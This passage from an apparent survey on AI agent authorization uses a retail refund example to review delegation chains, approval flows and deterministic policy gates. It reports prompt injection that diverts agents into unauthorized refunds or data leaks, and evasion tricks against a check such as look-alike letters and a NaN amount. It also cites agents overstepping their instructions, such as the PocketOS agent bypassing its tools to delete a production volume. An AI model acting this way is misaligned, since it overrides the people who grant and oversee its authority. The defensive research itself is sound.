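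Ma and colleagues also tested what agents do when the requester's permissions are not passed along with the request. In their test, an employee asks an assistant an ordinary planning question. The assistant can see only a public directory, so it asks a specialist agent in personnel, finance or security, which can read the full record. The employee is allowed to see only some of the fields in that record. In one run, an employee named Alex asked about a project's budget and received a supplier's sealed bid of $2,437,910 along with the permitted information.

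The team ran ten models three times in each of the three departments, for a total of 90 runs. Restricted information reached the employee in 70 of them. A language model counted these cases by comparing answers with the protected facts, and it had to quote its evidence. A search for exact marker strings found only 32 cases because the agents often paraphrased. The count of 70 is credible because a separate search for telltale phrases flagged 64 of those runs and none of the other 20.

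The 78 percent rate comes from a setup that the researchers made vulnerable on purpose, so it doesn't estimate how often company agents leak data. The handover did not carry the employee's identity or permissions, the specialist's instructions favored complete answers and trust in the assistant, and the database did not restrict individual fields. The rate does show that the models' caution was a poor substitute for the missing controls. In 30 runs, for example, the personnel agents never revealed anyone's pay, but they revealed performance ratings in 21. They seem to have judged how sensitive each fact was without establishing what this employee was allowed to see.

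The specialists could have found out by using a tool that sent questions to the assistant's side and returned the employee's verified identity and permitted fields with each reply. They used it in six runs, always after reading the record and only to ask about business matters. The tool's description mentioned only sending a question to the other agent, so a model had little reason to expect an authoritative answer about permissions. This weakens the evidence that the specialists were careless.

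To fix this, the researchers required every handover to include the original requester, the person or project in question, the fields the requester may see, and the question. Trusted code filled in the identity and the permitted fields, and rejected incomplete handovers before the specialist ran. No restricted information reached the employee in 20 new runs.

This result is promising, but the test was small. With 20 runs, the true rate could still be as high as 16 percent, and the only model in the retest was not one of the original ten. The specialist could still read the whole record and had only an instruction to withhold the rest. The researchers also set a low bar for completing a task, since an answer only had to contain a relevant keyword. In one repaired run, the code rejected three handovers, and the assistant used the public directory instead and reported that the budget was "allocation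 pending", which was safe but not very informative.

### Enforcing the chain outside the model

Dantuluri and Sundi start from a harsher assumption, that an attacker fully controls the model. They derive eight requirements for passing authority safely:

- Every grant traces back to a person.
- Authority only narrows at each step.
- A credential works only for its holder.
- Credentials are short-lived.
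- Keys change automatically.
- Revocation takes effect promptly.
- Logs record the whole chain.
- Software outside the model makes the access decisions.

They then compared these requirements with the default settings of four products. They ran LangGraph with a scripted agent, inspected the code of two other frameworks, CrewAI and AutoGen, and read the MCP authorization specification. The three frameworks met none of the eight requirements, which is consistent with Mellafe Zuvic's finding about LangGraph. MCP partly met some of them, but it has no rule for narrowing authority from one agent to the next. The ratings involve judgment, and two of the paper's tables differ on how far MCP covers key changes, revocation and logging.

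None of the nine standards examined covers all eight requirements alone, so the proposed design combines several in a *broker*, a program that issues a new token at each handover and checks every tool call. Each new token carries fewer permissions than the last, expires quickly and is bound to the receiving agent. The broker resisted 11 attacks on its design and rejected all 200,000 forged tokens. In 2,000 random scenarios with 8,100 possible actions, a compromised sub-agent could perform 1.5 actions on average, compared with all 8,100 when agents shared one broad token.

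These figures confirm that about 160 lines of code work as intended. They are weak evidence about real agents, because no live model took part and the figure of 1.5 is the average size of the tasks delegated in the scenarios. A retailer whose delegated task was "create refunds", without an amount, would still lose 8,000 euros. Both authors work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles, and they have not released the code.

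Tran-Truong and colleagues apply their attenuation rules in a system called DelegateGuard, which records every grant and its parent and checks each action against that record before the action takes effect. The system has been tested with live models. In 90 runs with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, agents exchanged messages and could try again after the system refused an action and explained why. Half the runs contained an attack. Data leaked in 38 of the 45 attacked runs without protection and in 9 with DelegateGuard. Agents also completed all 45 legitimate tasks with DelegateGuard in place.

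Attenuation accounts for only part of that drop. In a separate comparison with scripted agents, data leaked in 20 percent of attacked runs under both DelegateGuard and a plain list of permitted destinations. DelegateGuard also blocked ten other attempted violations that the list allowed. In five, an agent tried to keep working after someone had cancelled the task, and in the other five it tried to send the wrong data to a permitted destination. Records of who received what from whom are therefore most useful for enforcing cancellations and limits on particular data, and add little when the only restriction is where data may go.

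All nine remaining leaks came from one task, in which an agent had to post comments on a code repository that outsiders could read. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that no check of this type could have stopped these leaks, because its result depends on the agent, the purpose, the operation, the data labels and the destination, but not on the text itself. A harmless comment and one containing a secret can match on all five, just as the 80 euro and 8,000 euro refunds matched on scope.

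The system also depends on the first grant in the chain. When the researchers added one unnecessary external destination to that grant, 30 of 45 attacks succeeded, even though every later handover obeyed the rules.

### Whether agents need new building blocks

Kasselman and colleagues argue that existing standards, properly combined, cover most of what agents need. They worry that separate teams are reinventing solved problems and building incompatible systems. In their scheme, the agent has its own identity, token exchange carries the user's identity to the next service, transaction tokens protect the details inside that service, and identity chaining carries identity across company boundaries. They present the combination partly as a way to find out what is still missing.

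Ibrahim and Li argue in *Overlaying Governance* (2026) that OAuth is the wrong foundation for agents that delegate to other agents. A token's contents are fixed when the server issues it, but an agent may later meet a situation or devise an action that nobody listed in the token. Long delegation chains also require nested tokens. Ibrahim and Li propose recording each delegation as a relationship in a database, with conditions that software checks at every request. For example, an employee could let an agent read her mailbox only while the agent is running inside the company network.

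The mailbox example shows a real weakness in tokens that a server checks only for validity, but OAuth allows servers to check more than that. Kasselman and colleagues expect the receiving service to consult other policy systems too, and to drop a token when it is informed that circumstances have changed. Ibrahim and Li build on OpenFGA and add their rules to a company's existing ones. Their "primitives" are new kinds of record for an existing engine, so a company could use them alongside OAuth tokens.

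The experiments support the view that the necessary parts exist but companies have not assembled them. Ma and colleagues made the repair in their experiment with only a few mandatory fields and trusted code to fill them in, and Dantuluri and Sundi built their broker from established techniques. But both teams controlled every component. A retailer that runs both agents and the payment service has the same control and could adopt a similar design now.

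The case for new rules is stronger when the chain leaves the company. The helpdesk cannot look up the retailer's delegation records unless the retailer gives it access, so it must rely on what the token contains. Kasselman and colleagues recommend narrower tokens for each step, but the helpdesk still needs a way to verify that every earlier step narrowed the authority. Verifying this requires companies to agree on how to record and validate a chain. Prasad and colleagues, and McGuinness, propose such rules as additions to OAuth that would leave the existing tokens in place.

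## Consequential actions and human approval

Even when a company delegates authority carefully, some requests fall outside what anyone has granted. Dana's 300 euro refund is one of them, and a person has to decide on it. But people can't decide on every call an agent makes, so the company first has to work out which actions are worth interrupting someone for.

### Classifying actions by their effect

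A *consequential action* changes something outside the agent and is hard or impossible to undo. The tool's name is not a reliable way to identify one, because the same tool can have trivial or serious effects depending on its arguments. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of reports of file damage by agents, gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, a command that looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains.

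Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated reviewer in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The reviewer judges actions by their effects. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the reviewer evaluates the script's contents. It also treats a chain of commands as a single action.

Six properties of an effect matter most. The ticket example in the table comes from Pan and Hou's *Agent-First Tool APIs* (2026), which describes a system companies use to manage work in their stores. The last three rows draw on Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a later report on the same reviewer.

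| Property | Smaller effect | Larger effect |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | Refund 80 euros | Refund 8,000 euros |
| Recipients | Pay the customer's card | Pay a stranger's bank account |
| Number of records | Create one ticket | Create 50 tickets at once |
| Exposure of data | Upload code to a private repository | Upload the same code to a public one |
| Change of permissions | Grant read-only access to billing | Grant full administrative control |
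| Reversibility | Overwrite a scratch file | Delete rows from a production database |

These properties help a company decide how closely to check an action, but they don't determine whether anyone has authorized it. Dana's 80 euro refund is authorized, even though it is hard to reverse. An agent that looks up the address of a customer unrelated to its task changes nothing, yet it exceeds its authority.

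### A scoring scheme applied to refunds

Pan and Hou turn such properties into a score. Developers register each tool with a base risk of low (0), medium (1), high (2) or critical (3). At each call, the system adjusts that number:

| Condition | Adjustment |
|---|---|
| More than 10 entities affected | +1 |
| Entities belong to a different brand | +1 |
| Overwrites published content | +1 |
| Batch of more than 5 items | +1 |
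| No way to undo the action | +1 |
| Exactly one entity affected | −1 |
| Only the user's own store affected | −1 |

The system keeps the result between 0 and 3. At 2 or above, it suspends the call until someone approves it.

Suppose the retailer registers `create_refund` as medium, counts as a single store, and cannot cancel a refund once it has paid out. Dana's refund then scores 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 0 and runs without further approval, which is what the retailer wants. The 8,000 euro refund to a stranger's account also scores 0, because it too concerns one order and the scheme has no factor for amount or recipient. Changing the base risk would not help, because the two refunds would still get the same score. Both would score 1 and run at high, and both would score 2 and need approval at critical, including Dana's refund of 80 euros.

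The retailer could add two factors of its own: +2 for any amount over 200 euros and +2 for any destination other than the original payment method. The table compares the results, assuming the retailer also has a tool that accepts a list of orders.

| Refund | Original scheme | With the added factors |
|---|---|---|
| 80 euros to the customer's card | 0, runs | 0, runs |
| 300 euros to the customer's card | 0, runs | 2, needs approval |
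| 8,000 euros to a stranger's account | 0, runs | 3, needs approval |
| 40 refunds of 190 euros in one call | 3, needs approval | 3, needs approval |
| 40 refunds of 190 euros in separate calls | 0 each, all run | 0 each, all run |

Adding up factors can also let reassuring conditions cancel out a grave one. The deletion at PocketOS affected one storage volume in the company's own account. Even with a high base risk, such a deletion would score 2 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 1 and run unattended. A fixed rule that no agent may permanently delete production data without approval is safer here. Surapani and colleagues also want fixed rules for anything non-negotiable, and would use risk scores only to decide whether an otherwise permitted action needs extra approval or logging.

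A score also depends on the facts that go into it. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes an invented insurer whose policy sends any application with three or more material exceptions to a senior person. An application arrives with four. One program corrects an address, another removes a loss it considers a duplicate, and a third judges a discrepancy immaterial. Each stays within its remit, but together they reduce the count to one, so the senior person never sees the case. The paper proposes that the final step recount the exceptions from the original evidence. Likewise, the retailer's scoring software should take the amount and destination from the call, not from the agent's description of it.

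Pan and Hou report on four weeks of use, with 1,247 calls that changed something. The system raised the risk level unnecessarily in 23 of them, or 1.84 percent. This percentage somewhat understates the nuisance, because the system escalated only 18.3 percent of such calls on average, or about 228, so roughly one escalation in ten was unnecessary. The published figures do not cover calls that ran when someone should have reviewed them. The 8,000 euro refund would be an error of that kind.

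### Forty refunds of 190 euros

Suppose a customer's message misleads the agent into refunding 190 euros on each of forty orders assigned to Dana. Every refund is under her 200-euro limit and goes to the original payment method, but together they cost the retailer 7,600 euros, nearly as much as the single refund to the stranger.

Kurady and colleagues call this a *cumulative sum violation*. In their example, a purchasing agent may spend up to 100 dollars per purchase and 250 dollars per day. It makes three purchases of 90 dollars, each within the first limit, but the total of 270 dollars exceeds the second. As with single-refund references, only a check that keeps a running total can prevent this. Financial regulators have long dealt with the same problem through rules on structuring, which means splitting a transaction to stay below a threshold.

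*AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for AI agents, includes such a check. It keeps rolling daily, weekly and monthly totals and rejects any payment that would push a total over its limit. The totals include amounts reserved for payments that have been approved but not yet completed. Otherwise, two refunds processed at the same moment could each appear to fit under the limit and together exceed it. If the retailer capped each employee's refunds at 500 euros a day, the agent's third refund of 190 euros would fail. AESP lets an agent have several policies and allows an action if any one of them permits it, so the retailer would have to put the cap in every policy that permits refunds.

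The retailer also has to decide whose refund totals to cap. A cap per employee does not stop an agent that spreads refunds across the orders of twenty employees. A cap per recipient misses one person with several accounts, and Kurady and colleagues acknowledge that split identities defeat this type of check. Tracking several totals covers more cases. Refunds for the manager's recall would exceed an ordinary daily cap for good reason, so her approval should include a total for that batch.

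Surapani and colleagues' survey appears to show much weaker coverage of aggregate limits. It rates ten families of mechanisms against seven requirements, and "aggregation bounds" is the requirement they satisfy least. Information-flow control and provenance tokens cover it partially, and the other eight families do not cover it at all. The survey also finds no coverage in three complete configurations, including the Model Context Protocol with OAuth 2.1 and Amazon's Bedrock Agents.

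However, the survey's requirement concerns information, not money. An assistant permitted to read a calendar, a location history and an inbox can infer a relationship that none of them discloses alone. Software can add up refunds but has no comparable way to add up what a set of facts reveals. The survey's finding is therefore compatible with effective spending limits, such as the check on totals that kept every run within the cap in Ma and colleagues' retest.

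A narrower problem with information is easier to address. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Text planted in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, which it then proposes sending to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, and the request is forbidden only because of how the agent made the file.

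Their monitor records which sources each file came from. When the agent combines several files, the new file inherits all their sources, even if little of the content survives. Before a consequential action, the monitor compares this history with the user's restrictions. In tests with two small models, the agents carried out forbidden actions in 52 and 58 of 120 attacked runs. When the monitor could block them, the numbers fell to 6 and 7, and each agent completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate runs. Without a record of earlier steps, the monitor caught only 16 of 80 cumulative violations instead of 69. The user had to state the restriction in advance, and the monitor needed a nearly complete record of events. When part of the record was missing, the agents completed only 77 percent of legitimate runs.

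### When approval creates authority

When a rule singles out an action, someone has to approve it. An approval adds to the agent's authority only if the approver is entitled to decide, the request shows the exact action, and the agent cannot itself create the proof of approval.

The approver's entitlement comes first because the other safeguards cannot replace it. For the 300 euro refund, the retailer's systems must look up who may approve that amount and send the request to a manager.

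Proof of approval matters because the agent program often displays the confirmation window. When a manager clicks yes on "Refund 300 euros?", the payment service has no access to the window or the click. A faulty or compromised program could display 300 and send 3,000, or report a click that never happened. Kasselman and colleagues therefore specify that such a confirmation is not authorization by itself. It must lead to a grant that the authorization server issues and other systems can verify, and the authorization server makes the final decision.

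One way to obtain that grant is Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), which Fernandez, Walter and colleagues (2021) define in a final OpenID specification. It separates the device on which a person uses an application from the device on which they log in and consent. The OpenID Foundation also has a version for financial services, where the payer may be standing at a shop terminal or a fuel pump with no browser of their own. Based on the steps in Auth0's *User Authorization with CIBA*, Dana's 300 euro refund would proceed as follows:

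1. The agent program sends a request directly to the authorization server, identifying the manager and the refund.
2. The server acknowledges the request, and the program begins to check back for a response.
3. The server sends a notification to the manager's phone.
4. The phone retrieves the details from the server and displays them.
5. The manager approves or refuses, and the phone sends the answer to the server.
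6. If she approves, the server gives the agent program an access token.

The program can send the order, amount and destination in the `authorization_details` field from Rich Authorization Requests. Auth0 suggests this combination for confirming money transfers. The manager then sees the same fields that the server puts in the token, and the agent program cannot change what she sees or what the token contains. If the model has confused euros with cents, she sees 30,000 euros and can refuse. The payment service must still check the refund against the token.

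A request can also contain a short message for the approver. ConnectID (2026), an Australian digital identity scheme, requires that message to state the purpose in readable form.

CIBA fits this case imperfectly. Under CIBA, the server issues the token for the person who approves, so the token would name the manager, and the retailer would need another record that Dana asked for the refund. Kasselman and colleagues also note that CIBA covers only requests that the client starts. It does not map well to confirmations that become necessary partway through a task, which they expect to require further design work. IETF's *AI Agent Authorization* (2026) refers to a companion draft on keeping user confirmations as evidence.

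Another draft addresses how a system learns that it should request approval. The authorization interface that Gazitt and colleagues standardized returns only true or false. In *Authorization denied is no longer enough*, McGuinness proposes a way for the policy decision point to return "deny, but escalate". The system can then request approval and afterwards have the decision point evaluate the action again. An OpenID working group adopted the proposal as a draft in May 2026. According to the OpenID Foundation, its purpose is to obtain whatever a policy requires before it can authorize an action, such as a manager's consent.

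Some systems handle approval within the tool server. In Pan and Hou's design, the server suspends the call and stores all of it, including the arguments and the risk assessment. The agent can work on other tasks while the call is suspended. After approval, the server runs the stored call instead of accepting a new one from the agent. This ties the approval to exact arguments without a new token, but other services have to rely on the tool server's record that someone approved the call. A stored call can also go out of date before it runs.

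### What the approver sees

A formally valid approval is of little use if the approver cannot tell what it permits. Surapani and colleagues argue that a bare "Allow this action?" moves the confused deputy problem to the person, who lends authority without seeing what it is for. They recommend showing the operation, its arguments, the kinds of data involved, the sources that influenced the request and the scope of the delegation. The approver should also be able to narrow or edit the request. For the 8,000 euro refund, the most useful detail to show might be that the bank account came from a customer's message.

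Hossain and colleagues tested how much such information helps. They assigned each of 80 volunteers to one of four approval screens. Each volunteer decided on 12 requests, half of which were unsafe.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
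| User's restrictions and full event log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, with a summary of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The summary may have helped further, but with only 20 people per screen, the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Even with the best screen, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests, and they took twice as long as with the simplest one.

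A summary can also mislead an approver by leaving out facts. In another of Kurady and colleagues' invented cases, three programs summarize an insurance application one after another. Each summary is faithful to the one before it, but only one of five important facts reaches the underwriter, who reads the file carefully and approves the application. Careful reading cannot recover missing facts, so the approval screen should link each statement to the original record, as Hossain and colleagues' design does.

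### Approval fatigue

One objection to human approval, raised by Fisher and Galluzzo, is that people who see many prompts stop reading them. Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid professional testers working on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

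Anthropic sells the reviewer. The testers also had no systems of their own at risk, which may have made them careless. Carelessness would explain the low overall rate better than it explains the decline over a session. The volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study did much better, refusing 45 percent of unsafe requests even with the simplest screen. But reviewing was their whole task, and half of the requests they saw were unsafe. Approvers at a company see mostly legitimate requests, so their situation is closer to that of Anthropic's testers.

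Figures from ordinary use support the same conclusion. Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably safe, so the rate alone does not prove carelessness. The same users reject 39 percent of the agent's plans, which suggests that they read some requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts turned off. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of 16 participants said that they read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports. In 80 of them the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative.

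A long record of approvals is a weak reason to give an agent more authority. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, observes that repeated approval may come from habit or fatigue rather than growing trust.

The simplest remedy is to ask for approval less often. Dana has already specified the 80 euro refund, so the retailer does not need to ask her again if ordinary code confirms that the call matches her request. Surapani and colleagues would let low-risk reads proceed with logging, have a server check medium-risk operations, and require fresh approval for actions such as payments, deletions and changes of permissions. Applied literally, this rule would require a person to approve every refund. The retailer would do better to require approval only for refunds that exceed an existing grant.

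Making actions easier to undo also reduces the need for approval. The retailer could hold unusual refunds for a day before paying them, much as Railway now delays deletions. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests stating in the prompt whether the user can recover from a mistake, and requiring stronger confirmation for actions that can't be undone.

Other remedies replace many small approvals with one broader decision. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares several. "Always allow" reduces interruptions but quietly widens what the agent may do. Plan approval makes use of the attention people seem to give plans, but a plan may not specify amounts or recipients. *Options, Not Clicks* offers users limited permissions instead of a choice between allowing an action once and always allowing it. Users chose limited permissions 46.3 percent of the time, 3.5 times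 as often as with ordinary prompts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) examines a system in which people without a software background write reusable, plain-language rules about consequences. The system asks them again when a rule does not settle a case.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security* identified automatic screening of actions by risk as the only approach claimed to combine few interruptions with high security, but found no products that used it. Anthropic's reviewer comes close to this approach, and in August 2026 the company made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans.

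An automated reviewer can block a bad action, but it cannot give an agent authority the agent lacks. In an earlier test on 52 real cases where Claude Code had gone beyond its instructions, the reviewer missed 17 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user had asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the reviewer treated this as permission to overwrite the change's recorded history. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The retailer could use such a reviewer to stop suspicious refunds before they reach a manager, so she has fewer requests to read. The agent would still need her approval for a 300 euro refund that the reviewer lets through.

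## How the authority check decides

A manager's approval, Dana's 200-euro limit and her request for 80 euros affect a refund only if some component compares the agent's call with them before the money leaves. That comparison is the authority check. As a function, it takes six inputs and returns one of three answers:

```text
decide(principals, operation, target, arguments, grant, context)
    → allow, deny or ask
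```

| Input | In Dana's refund | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Principals | Dana, with the refund agent acting for her | Verified token |
| Operation | Create a refund | The model's call |
| Target | Order 4417 | The model's call |
| Arguments | 80 euros, to the original payment method | The model's call |
| Grant | One refund of 80 euros on order 4417 | A record of Dana's request |
| Context | Dana's limit, who handles the order, earlier refunds | Company systems |

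The model proposes the operation, target and arguments, and the check compares them with the principals, grant and context. The check can work even if an attacker has influenced the proposal, but the model must have no way to change the principals, grant or context. Mellafe Zuvic explains that injected text can make the model propose an attacker's account instead of the merchant's, but it cannot add that account to a list of allowed accounts that the model cannot edit. If the model could edit the list, the same text could change both the proposal and the list, and the two would match.

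Suppose the customer's message claims that a manager has approved 8,000 euros. The check has to look up the approval itself, not rely on the agent program passing it `manager_approved: true`. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) follows this principle in a system that turns written company policies into fixed rules. The system's check collects facts only from tool results and the user's messages, never from the model's own statements. Tool results can also contain unverified claims. The order system's record of a card payment is good evidence of how the customer paid, but the customer's message, which the agent also gets from a tool, is only evidence of what the customer wrote.

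Mellafe Zuvic would exclude model output from policy at every stage, including when people write the rules in advance. That would rule out NOMOS, where a model drafts the rules, and most methods that derive a grant from a user's sentence. CapScope takes a less strict approach, freezing a model's draft before the agent opens any files.

*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) defines a similar function, `authorize(T, P, Π)`. T is the tool call, P is a signed record of the agent's identity, permissions and limits, and Π is the policy. The function returns a decision and a signed log entry. It must give the same decision for the same inputs, always return an answer, and refuse if the agent's record is invalid or the policy is missing. A call may run only if the decision is "allow". The function has no separate input for what the user requested in this task, so it could give the same decision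 for refunds of 80 and 180 euros.

"Ask" is the least developed of the three answers. Uchibeke's specification includes it, but the reference software does not implement it. *POLAR* (2026) describes a system that can approve, veto or escalate a call, but its comparative tests cover only the veto. The system's escalation code searches the user's recent messages for words of consent, so a "yes" to a different question could count as approval.

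### ScopeGate's five stages and four refunds

ScopeGate, the control that Mellafe Zuvic built alongside the framework audit, examines each call in five stages:

1. **Scope.** It refuses any tool that the operator has not listed. ("Scope" here does not mean a label on a token.)
2. **Authorization.** It compares restricted arguments, such as an account, with a list of permitted values.
3. **Money ceiling.** It requires the amount to be a finite number between zero and a set maximum.
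4. **Idempotency.** It requires a key from a trusted source that identifies the request, so that the receiving service can recognize a repeat.
5. **Default deny.** It allows only calls that have passed every stage, and treats any error as a refusal.

ScopeGate answers only "allow" or "deny", and its policy stays fixed for the whole conversation. With a ceiling of 200 euros, it would refuse a 250 euro refund that a manager might approve, and allow 180 euros when Dana asked for 80. The retailer therefore needs to add the grant for the current task and the answer "ask":

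```text
tool is not create_refund                              → deny
order is not in the grant, or not assigned to Dana     → deny
destination is not the original payment method         → deny
amount is not a finite number above zero               → deny
amount differs from the grant                          → deny
agent has already used the grant                       → deny
amount is over Dana's limit, with no manager approval  → ask
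otherwise                                              → allow

any error or missing record                            → deny
```

Four calls on order 4417 then give these results:

| Refund the agent proposes | Dana asked for | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 euros to the original card | 80 euros | Allow | Matches the grant and is within her limit |
| 8,000 euros to the original card | 80 euros | Deny | Amount differs from the grant |
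| 80 euros to a new bank account | 80 euros | Deny | Destination not permitted |
| 250 euros to the original card | 250 euros | Ask | Matches her request but exceeds her limit |

The 250 euro refund goes to a manager because Dana did ask for it and a manager can supply the authority she lacks. If the manager approves, the retailer's software runs the check again with the approval in the context, and the check returns "allow". Nobody asked for 8,000 euros, so the check refuses that call. If it went to a manager instead, a tired manager might approve it and the attacker would succeed. For the same reason, "ask" comes after all the refusals in the list.

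Refusing the new bank account may block a legitimate request, such as one from a customer whose card has expired. Dana has no authority to send the money there, so someone who does would have to make a new grant.

### What ScopeGate's tests can show

Mellafe Zuvic tested ScopeGate with a fixed set of 48 attempts to get an unauthorized call through. Some disguised a value with changed capitals, invisible characters or look-alike letters. Others altered the tool's name, supplied the wrong type of data, used strange amounts or left out the idempotency key. The current version blocks all 48.

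An earlier prototype let through amounts of NaN ("not a number"), a special value that a number can have in many programming languages. The prototype refused amounts greater than the ceiling, but NaN does not count as greater than anything. A check is safer when it defines what it permits and refuses everything else, so the corrected code allows an amount only if it is finite and within the range.

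In another test, the model GLM-5.2 played the attacker for 40 rounds and learned the reason for each refusal. ScopeGate refused all 29 of its unauthorized calls. Nine other attempts were malformed, and two were harmless calls that ScopeGate allowed. Mellafe Zuvic also tested for wrongful refusals with ten legitimate calls from two models, and ScopeGate allowed all ten.

ScopeGate is ordinary code, so it will refuse the same 48 calls every time under the same policy. The test shows that this version blocks those 48 attempts, but it can't be used to estimate a failure rate for real attacks, because the attempts are not a random sample of them. Without the NaN case, the faulty prototype would have passed every test. The ten legitimate calls are weaker evidence. Even if they were a random sample of normal use, a check that wrongly refused a quarter of all legitimate calls would have about a 6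 percent chance of allowing all ten.

How often such a check has to intervene depends on the model and on the wording of the injected text. In the 27-model test, cheaper models attempted the unauthorized action far more often than flagships. GPT-4o mini attempted it in every trial, GLM-5.2 in about 9 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in none. In separate runs, Mistral Large attempted the action in 3 percent of trials when the injected text was crude and in 46 percent when the text presented the action as a necessary part of the user's task.

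Newer models also vary in how often injected text succeeds against them. In a July 2026 evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, it succeeded in 19 percent of attempts against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with full access, and in 0.09 percent against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks turned off. Replacing a model may therefore change a company's exposure considerably, while a fixed rule on refunds sets the same limits for any model.

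### A contest with human attackers

Uchibeke's company, APort, runs a public contest in which people try to talk an AI banking agent into making unauthorized transfers. The contest's easiest and hardest levels use the same model and interface but different policies.

At the easiest level, the policy allowed any recipient and high amounts. Participants succeeded in 588 of 788 attempts (74.6%). The model declined to propose a transfer in 202 attempts, and the policy check refused only five. At the hardest level, the agent had no permissions and a limit of $0. None of the 879 attempts succeeded, and nobody claimed the $5,000 prize.

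In the contest, participants could not get past the code by persuasion, even in sessions where they had convinced the model that a transfer was legitimate. This does not show that the policy can separate legitimate transfers from illegitimate ones, because a policy with no permissions blocks every transfer. An agent disconnected from the bank would have scored just as well. A retailer needs results for a policy that allows legitimate refunds and blocks the rest. The evidence is also limited because participants chose their own level and mostly relied on persuasion instead of technical attacks.

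The content of the policy matters as much as its enforcement. Uchibeke's sample refund policy checks the amount against a limit, and the currency and reason code against lists of permitted values. It has no rule about the order or the recipient, so it would allow a refund of 80 euros to a stranger's account. If the model fills in the reason code, checking the code shows only that the model chose one from the list.

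### What a deterministic gate guarantees

In *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, Bhattarai and Vu (2026) state the principle behind these results as a theorem. Their gate has a finite list of actions, A, and a function, σ, that takes an action, its parameters and the context and returns "allow" or "deny". If σ is correctly implemented, deterministic and free of language models, and every privileged call has to pass through it, then no sequence of model outputs can make the system carry out an action that is outside A or that σ denies.

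A call runs only after σ has allowed it. The model can change its proposals and make any number of them, but it cannot change σ or the context, so σ has allowed every call that runs.

The conclusion follows directly from the conditions, but a real system may not meet them. The PocketOS agent bypassed its registered tools when it deleted the volume, so the request would not have passed through a gate around those tools. ScopeGate's faulty prototype was deterministic and contained no model, but it implemented the ceiling incorrectly.

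Even when all the conditions hold, the theorem covers only which actions can run. Bhattarai and Vu distinguish *authorization security*, preventing actions that the policy forbids, from *overall safety*, which includes preventing harm from permitted actions. Someone allowed to send email can still send a harmful message. Under the manager's grant for the recalled batch, the agent might refund 50 euros to a customer who has already received a replacement. If the policy has no rule about replacements, σ allows the refund and the theorem still holds.

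Another theorem in the paper concerns systems that rely on a model to separate instructions from other text. If both arrive in one stream and the system can distinguish them only by content, some text an attacker could write has a non-zero chance of passing as an instruction. Bhattarai and Vu's reasoning, which they sketch, is that an attacker can copy any wording or formatting the model uses as a cue. The result also applies to models that act as judges if they read the same mixed text.

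The theorem does not establish how large that chance is; it could be one in two or one in a billion. Bhattarai and Vu accept that training may greatly reduce attacks in practice, so their case for deterministic checks also depends on how much harm a failure would do. They argue that a 5 percent success rate for attacks is unacceptable if a single success can expose credentials. A retailer that already budgets for some fraud might tolerate a small error rate on 80 euro refunds, but not on 8,000 euro ones.

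### Using what the agent reads

A fixed list of permitted values works when the company knows the values in advance, but often it does not. If a user asks an agent to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice, the agent has to search to learn which file to send. The search results may also contain an instruction to send a copy to someone else. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) presents SARA, a system designed to accept the file name from the search results but reject the extra recipient. Its design lets information the agent reads supply details for a task the user has authorized, but not expand the agent's authority.

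SARA begins by recording the operations, objects and recipients that the user's request permits. A separate model call then examines each tool result for text that urges an action. Such text may be legitimate, so SARA records it without blocking it. From then on, any call with real side effects must satisfy three conditions. It must fit the user's goal, any objects it depends on must come from earlier steps that SARA allowed and that succeeded, and every argument must have one of these kinds of support:

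- The user supplied it.
- An earlier authorized step produced it.
- It is a default that does not widen the task.

An argument with none of these is unsupported, and SARA refuses the call. If Dana asks for a refund of the delivery charge, the amount can come from the order system. If a customer's message contains an instruction to pay a certain bank account, that account is unsupported. It stays unsupported even if the agent copies it into a note and reads the note later, so an attacker's value can't gain authority just by being repeated.

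The researchers tested SARA on two suites in which injected text is meant to divert an agent. With GPT-4o mini, SARA reduced the attack success rate from about 16 percent in both suites to 0.06 and 0.17 percent. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the rate fell from 33 and 31 percent to about 0.6 percent. SARA also lowered the task completion rate by 6 to 12 percentage points when there was no attack. In attacked runs with GPT-4o mini, the models processed about twice as much input.

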